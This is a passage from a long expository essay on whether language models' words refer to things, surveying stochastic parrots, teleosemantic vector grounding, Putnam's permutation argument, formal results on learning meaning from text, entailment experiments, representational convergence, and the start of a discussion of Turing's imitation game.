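In 2021 Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave this position its slogan. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ("stochastic" means involving chance), they described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". They also warned that readers of fluent text will assume that somebody meant something by it. Much of the paper concerns other matters, such as the environmental impact of large models and the biases in undocumented text.

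"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that text from a language model is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. The claim about intent follows from Bender's earlier argument and is only as strong as that argument. The other two are claims about what a network contains, so experiments can test them, and there is now evidence that at least some networks build internal models of what their text describes.

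People often use the phrase "stochastic parrot" to dismiss AI in general. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, objected to this in a blog post in March 2026. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong that separates the claims people make with the phrase, Mitchell says that whole AI systems do not count as stochastic parrots. She also defends the phrase as protection against "anthropomorphic traps", in which people treat AI as human. The LessWrong post agrees that this is a problem but denies that the phrase was originally meant to guard against it, since the 2021 paper discusses the problem separately.

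Mitchell's distinction fits the paper's text, which uses "language model" for systems trained to predict strings. Present-day chatbots have had further training and may look things up before they answer, and the slogan was never an argument about them. It implies that, for a system trained only to predict strings, "Paris" is just a string that often appears near "Seine".

Some AI industry leaders have replied that people are stochastic parrots too, since they also repeat what they have heard. Bender told WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that people reuse others' phrases because the phrases mean something to them and because they want to communicate. She is right that repetition alone does not make people and models alike, but her answer assumes that a model has no communicative intent, which is part of the dispute.

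### Meaning as a role among other words

Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist, and Felix Hill, an AI researcher, replied in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that meaning doesn't have to reach outside language. They argued that it comes largely from *conceptual role*, the way a concept relates to other concepts. For example, someone who infers "it rained and it snowed" from "it rained" and "it snowed", and each of these from the combined sentence, knows what "and" means. The role of "Paris" would include being the capital of France, lying on the Seine, being north of Lyon and being a place one can visit.

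Piantadosi and Hill concluded that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because their internal states stand in many of the same relations to one another as human concepts do. They also argued that if meaning depends on how a system's internal states are related, nobody can rule it out by pointing to the system's design, its training data or its training to predict the next word. Researchers have to examine the states themselves. This is a good answer to the objection that a model "only predicts the next word", even if these relations turn out to be only part of meaning.

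A model's ability to relate "Paris" to other words in the right ways does not show that its "Paris" refers to Paris. Suppose a distant planet had a city its inhabitants called Paris, on a river called the Seine, in a country called France, and so on through every relation a text could mention. The model's word would fit both cities equally well. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar story in 1975 to argue that what a speaker's words refer to depends on the speaker's surroundings as well as on what is in the speaker's head. Replying that only one such city exists settles the matter only if something already ties the model's words to this planet. Piantadosi and Hill, whose paper is titled "Meaning without reference in large language models", can accept all this and deny that reference matters most.

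Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, goes further and argues that Harnad's problem does not apply to language models. He traces the problem to the *computational theory of mind*, which holds that thinking is the manipulation of symbols in an internal language of thought. If thoughts are strings of internal symbols, something has to give those symbols their meaning. He argues that natural language raises no such problem unless one adopts a questionable theory of meaning. On a *pragmatic* view, a word gets its meaning from the norms that govern how people use it, and nothing further has to connect it to an object. The problem would therefore return for language models only if one held that they too think in an internal language.

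Harnad, who restricted his problem to models of the mind, could accept part of this. By the pragmatic standard, nothing is wrong with the model's "Paris" so long as the model uses the word as competent speakers do, for example by not placing the city in Italy. It is harder to say what makes something subject to a norm. A speaker who says that Paris is on the Loire has made a mistake, and others can expect her to take it back, whereas a parrot that squawks the same sentence breaks the same rule without making a mistake. A language model will usually withdraw a wrong answer when a user corrects it, so it behaves more like the speaker than the parrot. Winograd's worry that a computer cannot be answerable for what it prints still applies, but it concerns responsibility more than what the word refers to.

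### Reference inherited from other speakers

The idea that a speaker's word "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon through a chain of use leading back to him comes largely from the American philosopher Saul Kripke, who developed it in the 1970s. The chain starts when somebody names a person, and it holds however little later speakers know about that person. Many people have heard of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the standard axioms of arithmetic. Richard Dedekind discovered them first, but when those people say "Peano" they are still talking about Peano, and what they say about him is false.

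Matthew Mandelkern, a philosopher, and Tal Linzen, a linguist, applied this to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). Bender and Koller describe a model's input as bare form, but Mandelkern and Linzen point out that people wrote the training text while using names to refer to things. They argue that this history may be enough to connect a model's words to the world. On this view, the model's "Paris" refers to Paris because it comes from a very large body of text in which people used the name for the city, even if the model has never seen the city and has few true beliefs about it. According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), the philosopher Koch developed a similar argument in 2025 for proper names and certain other terms, on the grounds that training passes on a reference that earlier speakers had already fixed.

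This is the simplest account of the Paris case, and it explains why a wrong answer can still be about Paris. But Kripke's chain requires each speaker to intend to use the name as the people she got it from used it. A speaker who learns the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. If that intention must be a mental state, the argument about intentions applies here too, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the model fails to meet the condition. Defenders can reply that the condition is meant to exclude people who deliberately change a name's use, and that a model trained to continue human usage has not changed anything. That seems reasonable for an ordinary name like "Paris", and it implies that reference requires less of a mind than many philosophers assume.

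A chain of use can only pass on a reference that somebody has already established. Harvey Lederman, a philosopher, and Kyle Mahowald, a linguist, discussed this limit in a 2024 paper on whether language models are more like libraries or librarians. They began by defending the library view, which they call *bibliotechnism*. It says that a language model, like a photocopier or a printing press, passes on content that people created. This view can explain new sentences, because a sentence nobody has written before may still get its meaning from words people have used before, but it has more trouble explaining new names.

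Suppose a woman describes the unnamed courtyard behind her building, which has a fig tree in it, and asks a model what to call it. The model suggests "Fig Court" and uses that name in its later replies. No earlier text used the name for this courtyard. One could say that the woman fixes the reference by accepting the suggestion, but that does not explain cases in which no person is involved. A model working on a large program may find a fault, label it, and leave notes under that label, which another copy of the model later uses to repair the fault. The label seems to refer to that fault, although no human has ever used it.

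Lederman and Mahowald say that such cases would be easy to explain if models had beliefs, desires and intentions, though they do not insist that models have them. They point out that *interpretationists* such as Dennett, who credit a system with beliefs and intentions if doing so explains its behaviour well, can solve the problem directly. Interpretationism also allows very simple creatures to have beliefs, so accepting this solution does not commit anyone to saying that models are conscious or intelligent. Anyone who rejects the solution has to find another source for the new name's reference, or deny that the label in the notes refers to anything, even though the second copy of the model used it to find the fault.

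### The vector grounding problem

*The Vector Grounding Problem*, by the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), makes the most detailed case that text-trained models can refer to things. It restates Harnad's question for systems that compute on vectors. Embeddings are less arbitrary than classical symbols, but a vector that resembles other vectors might still be about nothing. The paper appeared as a preprint in April 2023 and in its final form in a journal in February 2026.

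Coelho Mollo and Millière begin by separating five things that researchers call "grounding". Applied to the word "Paris", they are:

- *Referential grounding* connects the word to the city itself. A map of Paris has this connection too.
- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects the word to representations of perception and action in the same system, such as a memory of how the boulevards look.
- *Relational grounding* connects it to other words, such as "France" and "capital".
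- *Communicative grounding* is what two speakers do when they make sure that they both mean Paris in France and not Paris in Texas.
- *Epistemic grounding* connects the word to a store of information, such as a database entry on the city.

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding, which connects words to the things they stand for, can solve the problem. Relational grounding only connects words to other words. A database entry for Paris is another representation, so what makes it about Paris still needs explaining. Two speakers can agree on what they mean only if their words or thoughts already mean something. The paper makes the same objection to Harnad's own solution, because linking "horse" to stored images of horses does not explain what makes the images about horses. It allows a partial exception for logical words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely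 in relations, but these words do not stand for things in the world.

Harnad could object that his sensory copies come from real horses, through light and a retina. Coelho Mollo and Millière would reply that the grounding then comes from this causal path rather than from the copies being sensory. They then ask what kind of path is needed.

Here they draw on *teleosemantics*, a family of theories that explain what a state is about by its function, where function depends on history. Hearts thump as well as pump blood, but pumping is their function because earlier hearts kept their owners alive by pumping, which is why hearts exist today. Similarly, some neurons in the visual part of the brain fire when there is an edge in view. Evolution kept them because they did this, so their function is to indicate edges. If one fires when there is no edge, it has made an error. A function therefore provides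 a standard of correctness, which correlation alone does not.

On this basis, a state is about a thing if it meets two conditions:

1. It carries information about the thing, because of causal connections to it.
2. A history of selection, through evolution, learning or training, has given it the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the first condition as easy to meet, since information is everywhere. People who lived in Paris, visited it or read about it wrote the sentences that the model learned from, so the city influenced the text. The model's connection to Paris runs through other people, as many human connections do. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts about it are still about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that models differ substantially from people in depending entirely on such indirect connections.

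### How training could give a state a function

The second condition is harder, because a model learns from text by predicting text. A prediction is correct if it matches the next word, regardless of the facts about the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière give two arguments that training can still select states because they carry information about the world. They are more confident in the argument about further training.

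After a network has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on people's preferences between answers. The raters, or the guidelines they follow, favour answers that are helpful, harmless and honest, and honesty includes factual accuracy. Suppose the network sometimes prints that the Seine runs through Paris and sometimes that the Loire does. A rater prefers the first answer because it is true, and training then gives more influence to the internal states that led to "Seine". Because training strengthens those states on account of a fact about a city, they acquire the function of carrying information about that city. If the network later prints "Loire", its states have failed to perform that function. Only something with a function can fail in this way, so on this account occasional false answers are not evidence that a model's words lack reference.

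The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that this gives too much importance to a marginal procedure. Networks are already impressive after learning to predict text, so it would be odd if they gained intentionality only from a little extra training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system's output is and whether its states are about anything are separate questions. Many simple organisms have states that are about things in their environment, and a complicated system might have none. The reply is sound, but its result is a little uncomfortable. A network may give the same correct answer about the Seine before this extra training, yet by this argument its "Paris" would not refer to the city.

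Their second, more tentative argument would cover that network. The same situation can be described in many ways, so memorising sentences is a less efficient way to predict them than representing what they have in common. For example, many sentences about train journeys, flights, weather and wars depend on where Paris is, and a network that represents its location can use this one fact to predict them all. Training would then keep that representation because it matches the location of the real city. The clearest evidence comes from a small network trained on records of moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers changed that representation, the network's predictions changed accordingly. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this only in limited domains, since Othello has strict rules and most writing does not.

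It follows that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to refer to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that learns from recordings of everything people sense and do. It would have all the sensorimotor grounding anyone could want, but like a language model it would be learning from traces of other people's dealings with the world. They also doubt that the states of OpenAI's CLIP refer, because CLIP learned to match pictures with captions and success at that task depends only on the match. In Google's SayCan, a language model chooses which actions a robot should take, but the outcome of the actions never changes the model, so the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's words are about. Vision-language-action models are different. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that training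 keeps some of these models' states because they help a robot act successfully. The machines Harnad prefers can therefore qualify under the theory, but so can others.

### Whether the selected function is the right one

The most serious difficulty for the argument from preferences is that raters reward answers they believe. If most raters thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would strengthen the states that lead to "Sydney". One could say that these states have the function of tracking Australia's capital and that training has made them bad at it, or equally that their function is to track what raters will approve of and that they do this very well. In the Paris case both descriptions predict "the Seine", so the correct answer cannot show which is right. If the second is right, the model's states are about what raters approve of, even when the question is about a river.

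Coelho Mollo and Millière do not give much weight to such worries. They think that a theory of representation should be judged as a scientific explanation, and that the demand for a uniquely determined content is a misguided metaphysical one. This is partly fair, because the same puzzle arises for animals. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, and evolution favoured this because the things were usually flies. Biologists can study this behaviour without first settling whether the frog's brain represents flies or dots. Still, a representation about Paris is very different from one about what people will approve of, and it matters to users which one a model has.

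The strength of the objection also depends on the training signal. It is strongest when the only signal is a rater's opinion. It is weaker when raters look up the answer, because a fact about the river then affects which answer they prefer. It is weaker still when the signal is an outcome independent of anyone's opinion, such as whether a program runs. An assistant rewarded in training for getting travellers to Paris would have states selected for their connection with the city itself.

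Other critics reject the whole approach. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only referential grounding bears on the problem, but objects that the two conditions add another description of grounding without providing any. A reader of the blog post similarly objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that extra causal complexity changes nothing. Another reader asked how a language model differs from an automatic controller that keeps a machine at a set speed or temperature, since engineers also adjust a controller's internal states until it works.

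Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept the comparison with the controller. They explicitly do not claim that a language model understands anything, and they hold that neurons can represent edges without understanding what an edge is. They therefore offer an account only of aboutness, not of competence or experience. Cojocariu's objection is harder to meet because a critic can repeat it whatever conditions anyone proposes, but this also weakens it. If causes and a history of selection can never add up to meaning, it is unclear how brains produce meaning, unless they have something like the special causal powers that Searle proposed.

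Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that how a state got its meaning is separate from whether it has meaning independently of an interpreter. A function that comes from human raters therefore need not be merely derived, as the payroll program's reference to wages is. Similarly, shepherds breed and train a sheepdog for their own purposes, but when it sees a sheep, its perception is about the sheep, whatever the shepherd thinks.

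### The same network without the history

Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory makes history essential, so they consider a case where it is missing. They imagine an untrained network whose random starting numbers happen to be identical to those of a fully trained model. It would print the same sentence about the Seine. They hold that its "Paris" would refer to nothing, because no city ever influenced its states and no training ever selected them. A short period of further training would begin to change this.

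Rival theories of meaning imply different conclusions about this network. If meaning is conceptual role, the network's words mean exactly what its twin's words mean, because the internal relations are the same in both. By Gubelmann's standard, meaning would presumably depend on whether the network uses words according to the community's norms, which it does. The network lacks the chain of use that Mandelkern and Linzen rely on, although a user who types "Paris" might start a new one. On two of these theories, neither testing a model's behaviour nor examining the numbers inside it could by itself establish whether its words refer. Researchers would also need to know how the model came to be as it is, which is possible in principle for commercial models because developers keep records of training.

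Even a model with the right history may not refer to exactly what people refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility in their blog post that a model's states have "alien" contents, because training selected them for prediction and reward rather than for the needs of human life. The state behind the word "Paris" might track a mixture of the city, its reputation and the kind of writing that mentions it. They also ask which part of a system would have the content. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as a language model together with a *harness*, the program that calls the model repeatedly, runs its tools and tracks its progress. If an agent looks up the Seine on a map before answering, the content might belong to the model, to the model and harness together, or to a process that lasts only as long as the task.

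### Referential profiles

Joo Yull Rhee, a physicist at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, argued in June 2026 that both sides have too simple an idea of reference. Talk of words "hooking onto" the world suggests a link from one word to one object, an assumption Rhee calls referential atomism. People cannot inspect any such link when they judge that someone is referring to Paris. They go by whether that person can answer questions about the city, tell it apart from other places, accept corrections and keep to the subject. Rhee calls the whole pattern a *referential profile*, which in people also includes memories, perceptions and feelings.

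Rhee's second complaint is that theories of inherited reference do not explain how a network uses what it inherits. The history of how "Paris" has been used does not explain how a model selects what is relevant to Paris, France, and suppresses what belongs to Paris, Texas. On Rhee's account, a word's profile is spread over the network's adjustable numbers, where it overlaps with the profiles of other words, and the surrounding text determines which parts of it become active. A question about a river and the Louvre activates one profile, and a question about Texas activates another. He cites experiments that found internal features corresponding to particular things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, as indirect evidence. He concludes that models may have derivative reference, which they get from language and store in numerical form.

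Rhee's account explains how a model can use one name correctly for two cities, which theories of reference by inheritance do not. It is less helpful to anyone who doubts that text can pass on reference, since he takes that step from Mandelkern, Linzen and Koch. There is also some tension in calling the model's reference derivative, because Rhee holds that people attribute reference to one another on the basis of public performance, and that a speaker can refer to a thing without having perceived it. A model that answers the question about the Seine, distinguishes the two cities and corrects itself when challenged has much of that performance. It lacks the human way of realising the profile, through perception, memory and feeling, but Rhee allows that this absence does not rule out every kind of reference.

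## What has been proved about learning meaning from text

Bender and Koller's octopus story depends on the premise that a learner who sees only text cannot work out what the text means. Several researchers have tried to settle parts of this by proof, which requires them to specify what the learner sees, what counts as meaning and how exact the learner has to be. They define these differently, so results that seem to conflict are often about different things.

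### True sentences do not fix reference

Hilary Putnam argued that even a complete list of a language's true sentences, which is more than any real collection of text offers, would not settle what its words refer to. A world containing only Paris, Lyon and the Seine shows why. Its language has a name for each object, plus the predicates "is a city" and "lies on". The names can be reassigned so that "Paris" refers to the Seine, "the Seine" to Lyon and "Lyon" to Paris. If the predicates are reinterpreted to match, the same sentences stay true.

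| Expression | Usual reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Paris | the Seine |
| "the Seine" | the Seine | Lyon |
| "Lyon" | Lyon | Paris |
| "is a city" | Paris and Lyon | the Seine and Paris |
| "lies on" | Paris lies on the Seine | the Seine "lies on" Lyon |

"Paris is a city" is true on the usual reading. It is also true on the shifted reading, where "Paris" refers to the Seine and "is a city" applies to the Seine. "Lyon lies on the Seine" is false on both readings. Longer sentences such as "Not every city lies on the Seine" also keep their truth values, because words like "not" and "every" depend only on the pattern, which has not changed.

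Button gives the general theorem in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*. A model of a set of sentences is an assignment of things to words that makes all the sentences true. Any set of sentences with a non-trivial model has several different models with the same structure, and no further sentence in the same language would tell them apart. Putnam also showed that knowing how truth values would vary in other circumstances doesn't settle what words refer to. He defined "cat\*" and "mat\*" so that in the actual world cherries are cats\* and trees are mats\*, but "A cat is on a mat" and "A cat\* is on a mat\*" have the same truth value in every possible world.

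The idea goes back to an objection that the mathematician Max Newman made to Bertrand Russell in 1928. Russell had held that people know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any large enough collection of things can be arranged to have any given structure, so on Russell's view people would know little about the world except how many things are in it.

The permutation argument isn't specific to machines. If it shows that "cat" has no definite reference when a language model uses the word, it seems to show the same when people use it. Putnam did not accept that conclusion, as PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* notes. He was attacking metaphysical realism, the view that truth is a correspondence between words and a world independent of minds. An obvious reply to the argument is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam answered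 that this explanation is just more theory, since a shifted reading can reinterpret "cause" too.

The philosopher David Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that the causal link has to exist, and that it doesn't matter whether some shifted reading also makes the description of the link true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* reports that most philosophers appear to side with Lewis, although some have rebuilt Putnam's argument in forms that may escape his reply. Putnam himself had rejected the argument by 2015, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*.

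If Lewis is right, what people's words refer to depends on more than the sentences they accept. The same might be true of a language model, because history connects its training text to Paris. The theorem shows only that accepted sentences can't fix reference by themselves. The shifted reading preserves which sentences follow from which and which expressions refer to the same thing, so a learner might recover these relations from text even if it could never recover reference.

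### What assertions reveal about code

Bender and Koller also discussed a model that learns a programming language from code without ever seeing the code run. Programs contain a helpful kind of line, the assert statement, which stops the program if a condition is false:

```
x = 3
assert x == 3
assert x + 2 == 5
```

Programmers expect their assertions to pass. Someone who had never seen this language could therefore learn from many such lines that `=` sets a value and `+` adds. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked whether assertions are enough to recover what every expression means. Their setup works as follows:

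1. Every expression has a value, which may depend on the code around it.
2. The learner can be any algorithm. It may pick two expressions and some surrounding code, ask whether the two have the same value there, and always get the right answer. It can ask as many questions as it likes, but it must stop at some point.
3. For each expression, the learner writes down a representation.
4. A second program receives the representations of two expressions and some surrounding code. It has to decide whether the expressions have the same value there, and it cannot ask any questions.

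The learner *emulates* the meaning of a class of languages if the second program is always right for every language in the class. This definition concerns only whether expressions have the same value. A learner that gave `4` and `2+2` the same label would pass even if nothing connected the label to the number four, so success would be consistent with the permutation argument.

Merrill and colleagues proved that emulation is possible if an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. They call such languages strongly transparent. Simple arithmetic is an example, and a language where `x` can be 3 in one place and 8 in another is not. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and stops at the first one that has the same value as its expression:

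```
def emulate(expression, same_value):
    for position, candidate in enumerate(all_strings()):
        if same_value(expression, candidate):
            return position
```

For `2+2` and `1+3` the first match is `4`, so both get the position of `4` in the list. The search always ends, because the expression itself is in the list. The second program then only has to compare two numbers.

The negative result uses a family of languages that are identical except for the value of one hidden constant, M. M is a whole number in most of them and infinite in one. Their programs look like this, with different numbers in place of 1000:

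```
def leq():
    return 1000 < M

print(leq())
```

The learner has to represent `leq()` and `True` so that the second program can decide, for any number in the code, whether the two have the same value. Suppose M is infinite. The learner queries 5, then 80, then 1000, and gets the answer "same" each time. It has to stop eventually. If 1000 was the largest number it tried, it would have gotten the same answers if M had been 1001, and so it would have produced the same representations. But for a program containing 2000, the correct answer is "same" if M is infinite and "different" if M is 1001, so the second program must be wrong in one of the two languages. The same argument applies to any learner, because there is always a possible M just above the largest number it tried.

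The proof is correct, but it is weaker evidence against learning from text than it appears. A learner who could run these programs would have the same problem, because each run reveals only whether one particular number is below M. Finitely many observations cannot rule out infinitely many possibilities, whether or not the observations are text. The proof also assumes that the second program cannot make queries. A single query about the number it was given would always provide the right answer.

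The learner must also succeed for numbers of any size and never make a mistake, which is much stricter than any standard people meet. Merrill and colleagues point out that if the numbers have an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range. For numbers up to a million, this takes about 20 questions.

Natural language doesn't meet the condition of the positive theorem, because words like "she" and "here" refer to different things in different contexts. This doesn't mean that the negative theorem applies to it. Merrill and colleagues give an English version of their example, in which later sentences are about an unspecified number, but they don't claim to have proved anything about natural languages. They expect natural languages to be harder than code because the value of an English expression can depend on the situation as well as the surrounding words. But real text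 also contains clues besides assertions that two expressions have the same value, including how often people say things.

### Entailment from what speakers bother to say

One sentence *entails* another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proved that a learner can detect entailment from the probabilities of texts alone, given certain assumptions about their writers.

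They begin with speakers who choose at random, with equal probability, among the sentences they believe. If everyone speaks this way, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx)

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. Suppose half the speakers have one cat and half have two. A speaker with one cat can either say "I have a cat" or stop. A speaker with two cats can also say "I have two cats", which gives three choices.

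- "I have two cats. I have a cat." has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18. So does "I have two cats" said twice. The probabilities match, and the first sentence does entail the second.
- "I have a cat. I have two cats." also has probability 1/18, since only two-cat speakers can produce it. But both groups can say "I have a cat" twice, which has probability 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/9 = 13/72. The probabilities differ, and having a cat does not entail having two.

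Nobody talks like this, so the main theorem concerns more realistic speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice. A Gricean speaker prefers sentences that tell the listener something new and avoids long or complicated ones. If $ marks the end of a text, the test becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The left side measures how likely the speaker is to say y after x, compared with stopping. The right side measures how likely the speaker is to repeat y, compared with stopping. A repetition conveys nothing new, so the right side shows how readily speakers say y when it is uninformative. If the two sides are equal, y is just as uninformative after x, which suggests that x already implied it.

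This result is a counterexample to the idea that text carries no information about meaning, because a learner who knew only the probabilities of texts could use them to find a relation that depends on what sentences mean. Merrill and colleagues also prove, more generally, that a learner can in principle recover any such relation if, whenever two candidate meanings disagree about it, some text is more probable under one than the other. This condition is weak, but the proof does not provide a method for recovering the relation. Even this learner could not recover reference, since two readings that differ only by a permutation of what the words refer to agree on every entailment.

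The test itself depends on several assumptions that real text does not fully meet:

- *Speakers say only what they believe.* The theorem tolerates honest mistakes but has no room for lies or fiction.
- *Speakers never repeat information for its own sake.* Merrill and colleagues acknowledged that real speakers do, for instance in case a listener missed something.
- *The model knows the exact probability of every text.* With simple counting, a test on four-word sentences would need about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly as much as GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would need about 10¹⁷. A neural network can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test uses the probability of a sentence followed by itself, and training gives a network little reason to estimate something so rare accurately.

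The theorem also had a gap. According to an erratum, the two sides can be equal when y almost contradicts x, so the test can indicate an entailment that isn't there.

Merrill and colleagues first tried the test on an artificial language with seven utterances and three possible situations. Given enough text from simulated Gricean speakers, even a simple model that predicts each utterance from the previous two could distinguish entailing pairs from other pairs better than chance.

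The test on real models came two years later. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, took the logarithm of both sides and subtracted one from the other:

score = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

According to the theorem, the score should be about 0 if x entails y and higher if it does not. The researchers computed this score with models ranging from GPT-2 to the largest Llama 2, on four large collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The score separated entailing pairs from others better than chance and better than a baseline that used only sentence length, but entailing pairs had the higher scores, the opposite of what the theorem implies. With its direction reversed, the test generally worked better for models that predicted text better. For sentences that differed in "and" or "or", the test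 worked better in its original direction.

The reversal probably comes from the assumption about repetition. Merrill and colleagues searched several kinds of text for sentences already implied by the five sentences before them, and found them in 0.24% of cases in Wikipedia and 1.88% in a collection of news articles. They estimated that Gricean speakers would produce such sentences less than once in 10,000. About 44% of the examples were repetitions, such as a reviewer who complained about a lemon in his beer and then stressed that it was not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. Allowing for listeners who miss things did not explain the reversal. A better explanation may be that people like to state a conclusion after giving the reasons for it, which would make an implied sentence more likely than an unrelated one. Merrill and colleagues present this as a first attempt and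 say that errors in the models' probabilities might be responsible instead.

The experiment supports the broad claim that next-word prediction captures information about entailment, but it counts against the specific theory of why this happens, because the theory predicted the opposite sign. Using the score also requires knowing in advance which direction applies to which sentences, and that information did not come from text alone.

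### Matching one vector space to another

In the three-object example, the shifted reading of "is a city" picks out the Seine and Paris, which don't have much in common. A learner who assumed that similar words pick out similar things would reject that reading. Lewis similarly argued that words tend to refer to natural groups of things, such as cats, rather than odd ones, such as cats\*. Embeddings record which words are similar, so researchers have asked whether similarity alone can match words to things, or at least to other words.

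Suppose the distances between three English words are 1 for "dog" and "cat", 3 for "dog" and "moon", and 3.5 for "cat" and "moon". A Spanish model has the same three distances among "perro", "gato" and "luna". Only one way of pairing the words preserves all the distances, and it is the correct translation. If "dog" and "cat" were equally far from "moon", swapping them would fit just as well. The method therefore needs the two spaces to have similar shapes without this kind of symmetry.

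In 2017 Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and colleagues at Facebook did this with full vocabularies. They learned English embeddings from English text and Spanish embeddings from Spanish text, then, without a dictionary, trained a program to rotate one space until it resembled the other. The program's first choice of translation was right for about four in five English words when translating into Spanish, and about a third when translating into Chinese. A year later Anders Søgaard and two colleagues found that the method failed almost completely for Finnish and Estonian, and did badly when the two sets of texts covered different subjects.

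Søgaard later used such results to answer the octopus story. He argued that words occur together in similar patterns in every language because people everywhere write about the same fairly stable world. He also argued that representations of what people see have a structure similar to these patterns. He concluded that a learner can probably work out from raw text what words refer to.

The conclusion goes further than the evidence. Matching English to Spanish is only translation, and Fodor argued, in criticizing procedural semantics, that translation leaves open what either language is about. Matching words to images comes closer to connecting words to things, but the learner then has images as well as text. Still, the results weaken Bender and Koller's position. If the shape of a language's vector space nearly determines how its words line up with pictures, then text contains most of the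 information needed to connect words to things, and the learner needs only a little outside help. This is an empirical finding about particular spaces, and no theorem guarantees that a good match exists or is unique.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the match between language and vision models improves as the networks grow. The researchers gave pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether items that were neighbours in one model's representation space were also neighbours in the other's. Larger models agreed more. The researchers suggested that networks with different data and designs are converging on one statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's ideal forms. The highest agreement score was about 0.16, on a scale where 1 means identical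 neighbours, and they left open whether that is a lot.

Their explanation starts from events in the world, which pictures and sentences record in different ways. A good embedding, on this account, captures how much more often two events a and b occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If two things occur together four times as often as chance, their pointwise mutual information is log 4, whether a camera or a writer recorded them. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states an assumption behind this picture, which is that every kind of data comes from one hidden space of states through its own process. A photograph is then g₁(z) and its caption g₂(z) for the same state z. Real data fit this assumption only in part, because a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and people write a great deal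 about debts, promises and numbers, which nobody can photograph.

Later work has weakened the claim. Bigger networks use longer vectors, which are more likely to resemble each other by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examined the evidence, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) interprets the results to mean that some of the reported convergence may be spurious correlation of this kind. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that better models tend to be more alike only when researchers measure similarity by overlap between neighbours. It also notes that researchers disagree about what the models are supposed to be converging towards.

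If brains share the same ideal representation, anything that brings models closer to it should also make them more similar to recordings of brain activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) aims to test this prediction.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that separately trained text and image embeddings have a common structure, but rejects the Platonic interpretation of that structure. It argues that reality, or the probabilities of events in it, is not a representation, so representations cannot literally converge to it. This is a fair objection to the wording. Huh and colleagues could keep their empirical claim without the philosophical one by saying that the networks are becoming similarly accurate about the same probabilities.

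A more serious difficulty remains even if the convergence is real. The puzzle about whether a frog's brain represents flies or dots, which philosophers call the disjunction problem, also arises for a network's states. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that measuring how representations vary together cannot resolve it, because both descriptions fit the same data. Even a perfect match between two networks' representations would leave the question open. The paper suggests studying what a network uses a representation for when it does a task, which comparing distances between vectors does not reveal.

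## Tests of behaviour

The theorems describe ideal learners, so they don't show what any actual system can do with language. The direct way to find out is to question the system. Researchers have proposed a series of behavioural tests since 1950. Machines have now passed many of the best known, and each success has led to an argument about what the test measured.

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with a game. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

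In Turing's sample questions and answers, an imaginary witness declines to write a sonnet, finds a checkmate, and takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764. Its answer, 105,621, is 100 too low. Turing did not comment on the error, but a machine trying to pass for a person would have good reason to make it.

Turing admitted that the imitation game might be unfair to machines, since a machine could do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He replied that this objection need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well anyway. Success would therefore count in a machine's favour, though failure would show little. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

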